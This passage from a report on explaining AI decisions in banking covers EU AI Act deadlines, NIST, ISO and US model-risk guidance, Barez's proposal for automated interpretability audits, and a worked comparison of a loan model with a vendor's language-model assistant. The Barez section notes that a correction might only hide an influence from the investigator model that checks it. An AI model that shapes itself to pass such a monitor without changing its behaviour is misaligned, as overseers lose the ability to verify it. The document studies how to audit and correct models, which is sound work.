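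The Act will cover a high-risk system that was in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. A private bank that launches a loan model in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside these rules for years. The regulation does not settle whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change.

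The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards arrive. Commission officials said they were preparing guidelines to fill the gap. If the guidelines are late too, banks will have to show "sufficient" transparency in December 2027 without an agreed way to measure it.

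### NIST, ISO and American bank regulators

NIST published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its intended users should be able to understand them, and they should correctly reflect how the system works. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. This last principle fits the experimental evidence, because warnings that a model is likely to be wrong helped people more reliably than explanations did. But the principles are voluntary and set no minimum standard for understanding, accuracy or confidence.

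The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 comes closest to an official guide for choosing a method. It describes ways to meet different stakeholders' aims for explainability and the stages of a system's life at which they apply. A company can use it to narrow its options, but still has to decide what question an explanation must answer and how good the explanation must be.

American banks also have rules on model risk, the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. *What Model Risk Guidance Update Means For Banks* (Coleman, Stapleton and Naimon, 2026) reports that in April 2026 three federal regulators replaced the guidance they had used since 2011. According to Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2*, the new guidance covers development, validation, monitoring, governance, documentation and oversight of vendors. It calls for more scrutiny of models that support critical decisions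 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

KDOA (2026), a consultancy that sells help with such rules, describes the guidance as principles-based. Banks have more freedom to choose their controls, but they can no longer rely on a checklist and must be able to defend each choice. Two banks could reach different decisions about whether validating a loan model includes testing its explanations for faithfulness.

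The guidance covers conventional machine learning, including the loan model, but excludes generative AI and agents. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) says that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing so fast, but that banks must still manage the risks. On 4 November 2026 one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued a framework to help its examiners assess these systems. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that examiners may consider whether a bank can explain or trace outputs and reverse a decision, and whether the model comes from a third party. The framework creates no new requirements, so banks still have no standard for what counts as explaining an output.

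### Barez's plan for automated audits

Filling in the seven entries by hand would take a lot of skilled work. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Fazl Barez's Oxford research agenda from January 2026, proposes software that could do much of this work for language models. A doctor or other expert would question a model in ordinary language, get a faithful answer in familiar terms and tell the software what to correct.

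The design has three parts. The target is the model the expert uses. The investigator, a second language model, reads the target's internal activity and answers questions about it. An agent turns the expert's request into steps and chooses the tools.

In Barez's main example, a doctor asks why the target model advised against surgery for a 72-year-old. The agent forms competing hypotheses, such as that age counted against surgery directly or that it raised a general estimate of risk. It finds the components involved, tests them on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few, and explains the result in medical terms. If the doctor says age counted for too much, the agent tries several corrections on other cases and proposes one that fixes the problem with little damage. After the doctor approves it, the agent checks whether the correction worked, whether other abilities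 suffered and whether the model now relies on a substitute for age, such as date of birth. Later stages check for invented facts and test whether clever prompts or further training can undo the correction.

Researchers would train the investigator on cases where they know the answer. For example, they would instruct the target to respond as Harry Potter, record its internal activity and train the investigator to identify the persona from that record. They would then know which properties the investigator can detect reliably, but they would know much less about how well it detects properties that were not in its training.

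The agenda addresses several of the seven requirements. The agent learns from results which method suits which problem, and the software tests an explanation's faithfulness by changing whatever the explanation says is important. The main measure is how many planted errors experts catch with help, compared with experts who have no help or who see only the target's written reasoning. Barez also counts how often an explanation makes experts reject a correct output. The software keeps each correction as a question and answer, so 20 experts working separately could combine their records. But the main list of baselines omits prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, both of which beat sparse autoencoders at steering in AxBench.

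One of the checks is circular. To remove the influence of a patient's hair colour, the software adjusts the target until the investigator answers "no" when asked whether hair colour matters. It then asks the investigator the same question to confirm the correction, but the adjustment may only have hidden the influence from the investigator. A better check is to change the hair colour in real cases and see whether the recommendation changes. The agenda includes such behavioural tests, and a company should give them far more weight.

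Corrections are also permanent and affect every later user, so a mistaken expert could do lasting harm. In one of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and is out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The agenda treats jet lag as the more likely explanation and proposes steering the model accordingly. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, so this correction could make the model more dangerous. A bank would want a second expert to approve each correction and would have to revalidate the changed model.

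Barez presents this plan as a proposal. The earlier tools it builds on mostly read a model's internal activity without changing the model. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Barclays analysts' monitor for agents, both from 2026, cover parts of the plan, but neither lets a loan officer correct a model by describing its mistake.

### One specification for two systems

Suppose a European bank fills in the seven entries for its loan model and for an assistant, a language model that the bank can reach only through a vendor's online service. The assistant reads applicants' bank statements and letters and labels their income "steady" or "irregular". Loan officers use the label to decide whether to request more evidence.

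For the loan model, the question is which single change would have led to approval. The bank decides to accept a drop in accuracy of up to one percentage point, then trains a short scoring system. The scoring system is two points less accurate than the network, so the bank keeps the network and runs it on altered applications. Lower credit use also means lower balances, so the bank changes both inputs together. An applicant who scored 0.60 would have scored 0.49 with 40% of their credit in use instead of 60%.

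This answer comes directly from the model, so the bank can check every letter automatically before sending it. To test whether the advice helps, the bank gives some refused applicants the usual list of reasons and others the new letter, then compares how many in each group get a loan within a year and keep up the payments. Article 86 would need a separate entry, because telling an applicant one useful change does not explain the system's role or the main elements of the decision.

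For the assistant, the bank needs to know which passages led to the label. It has no access to the weights, so it can't use Barez's tools, but it can ask the assistant to cite passages and then test the citations by removing text. Suppose the assistant cites a letter about seasonal work. With all the documents present, it labels the income "irregular" in 19 of 20 runs. Without the letter it does so in 4, and without a different letter of similar length in 18. These results support the citation. If removing the first letter had made no difference, the citation might be false, or another document might contain the same information, so the bank would have to remove both and try again.

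This test takes 60 paid runs per label. With 200 applications a day, testing every label would take 12,000 runs daily, so the bank would probably test only a sample. Officers would then mostly see unchecked citations. The bank should also compare the assistant with a spreadsheet that measures how much monthly deposits vary. If the spreadsheet works as well, the bank may need the assistant only for letters.

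| Entry | Loan model | Vendor's assistant | What carries over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question, audience and decision | Which change would have led to approval? For the applicant, who may reapply | Which passages led to the label? For the officer, who may request evidence | The form of the statement |
| Method | Run the network on altered applications | Remove passages and rerun | The selection rule |
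| Faithfulness | Check every letter | Test a sample with repeated runs | Changing what the explanation names |
| Simpler alternative | The usual list of reasons | A spreadsheet of deposits | The design of the trial |
| Updates | The bank chooses the date and keeps the old model for 60 days | The vendor may choose the date, so the bank reruns 200 old files each week | The fixed set of cases |
| Cost | 230 quick runs to try each input alone | 60 paid runs for each label tested | The way of measuring it |
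| Records | An auditor can reproduce the explanation exactly | An auditor can see what the officer saw, but may be unable to rerun a retired model | Most of the record's format |

The bank could reuse the procedure for the second system but not the results, so it would save time on planning and very little on testing. It would also depend on the vendor to announce updates and keep old versions available, so it should negotiate both before signing a contract.

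The assistant would probably count as high-risk under the law because it helps assess creditworthiness. A bank that adapts a general-purpose model for this use may take on the provider's duties, and would then have to document a model it cannot inspect. In the United States, the problem is instead that the new model-risk guidance covers the loan model but not the assistant.

### How far existing proposals meet the list

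The evaluation standards of Orgad, Sanchez and Yu, Moshkovitz and their colleagues are strongest on purpose and faithfulness, while the official rules contribute most on records. Limited access is a gap in both, and in the formal theory, the Standard Interpretable Model, because none of them gives a bank a definite rule for choosing a method when it can only send text to a vendor.

| Requirement | Formal theory | Evaluation standards | Official rules |
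| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question, audience and decision | Partly: specifies the user but not the decision | Yes | Partly: Article 86 specifies the recipient and the broad content |
| Rule for choosing a method | Partly: shows how to build a model, but not what to do with a closed one | Partly: help compare methods, but set no rule for limited access | Partly: the ISO/IEC specification gives guidance |
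| Test of faithfulness | Partly: measures violations, but a residual remains unexplained | Yes | Partly: NIST states the aim without a pass mark |
| Comparison with simpler alternatives | No | Partly: only Orgad and colleagues make it central | Left to the company |
| Stability across updates | No | Partly: cover resampled data and other model versions | Partly: cover changes to the system and monitoring, with no test for explanations |
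| Cost and running time | No | No | Partly: Article 13 covers the system's computing needs |
| Records for an auditor | No | No | Partly: cover logs and documentation, but do not specify what an auditor needs to reproduce an explanation |
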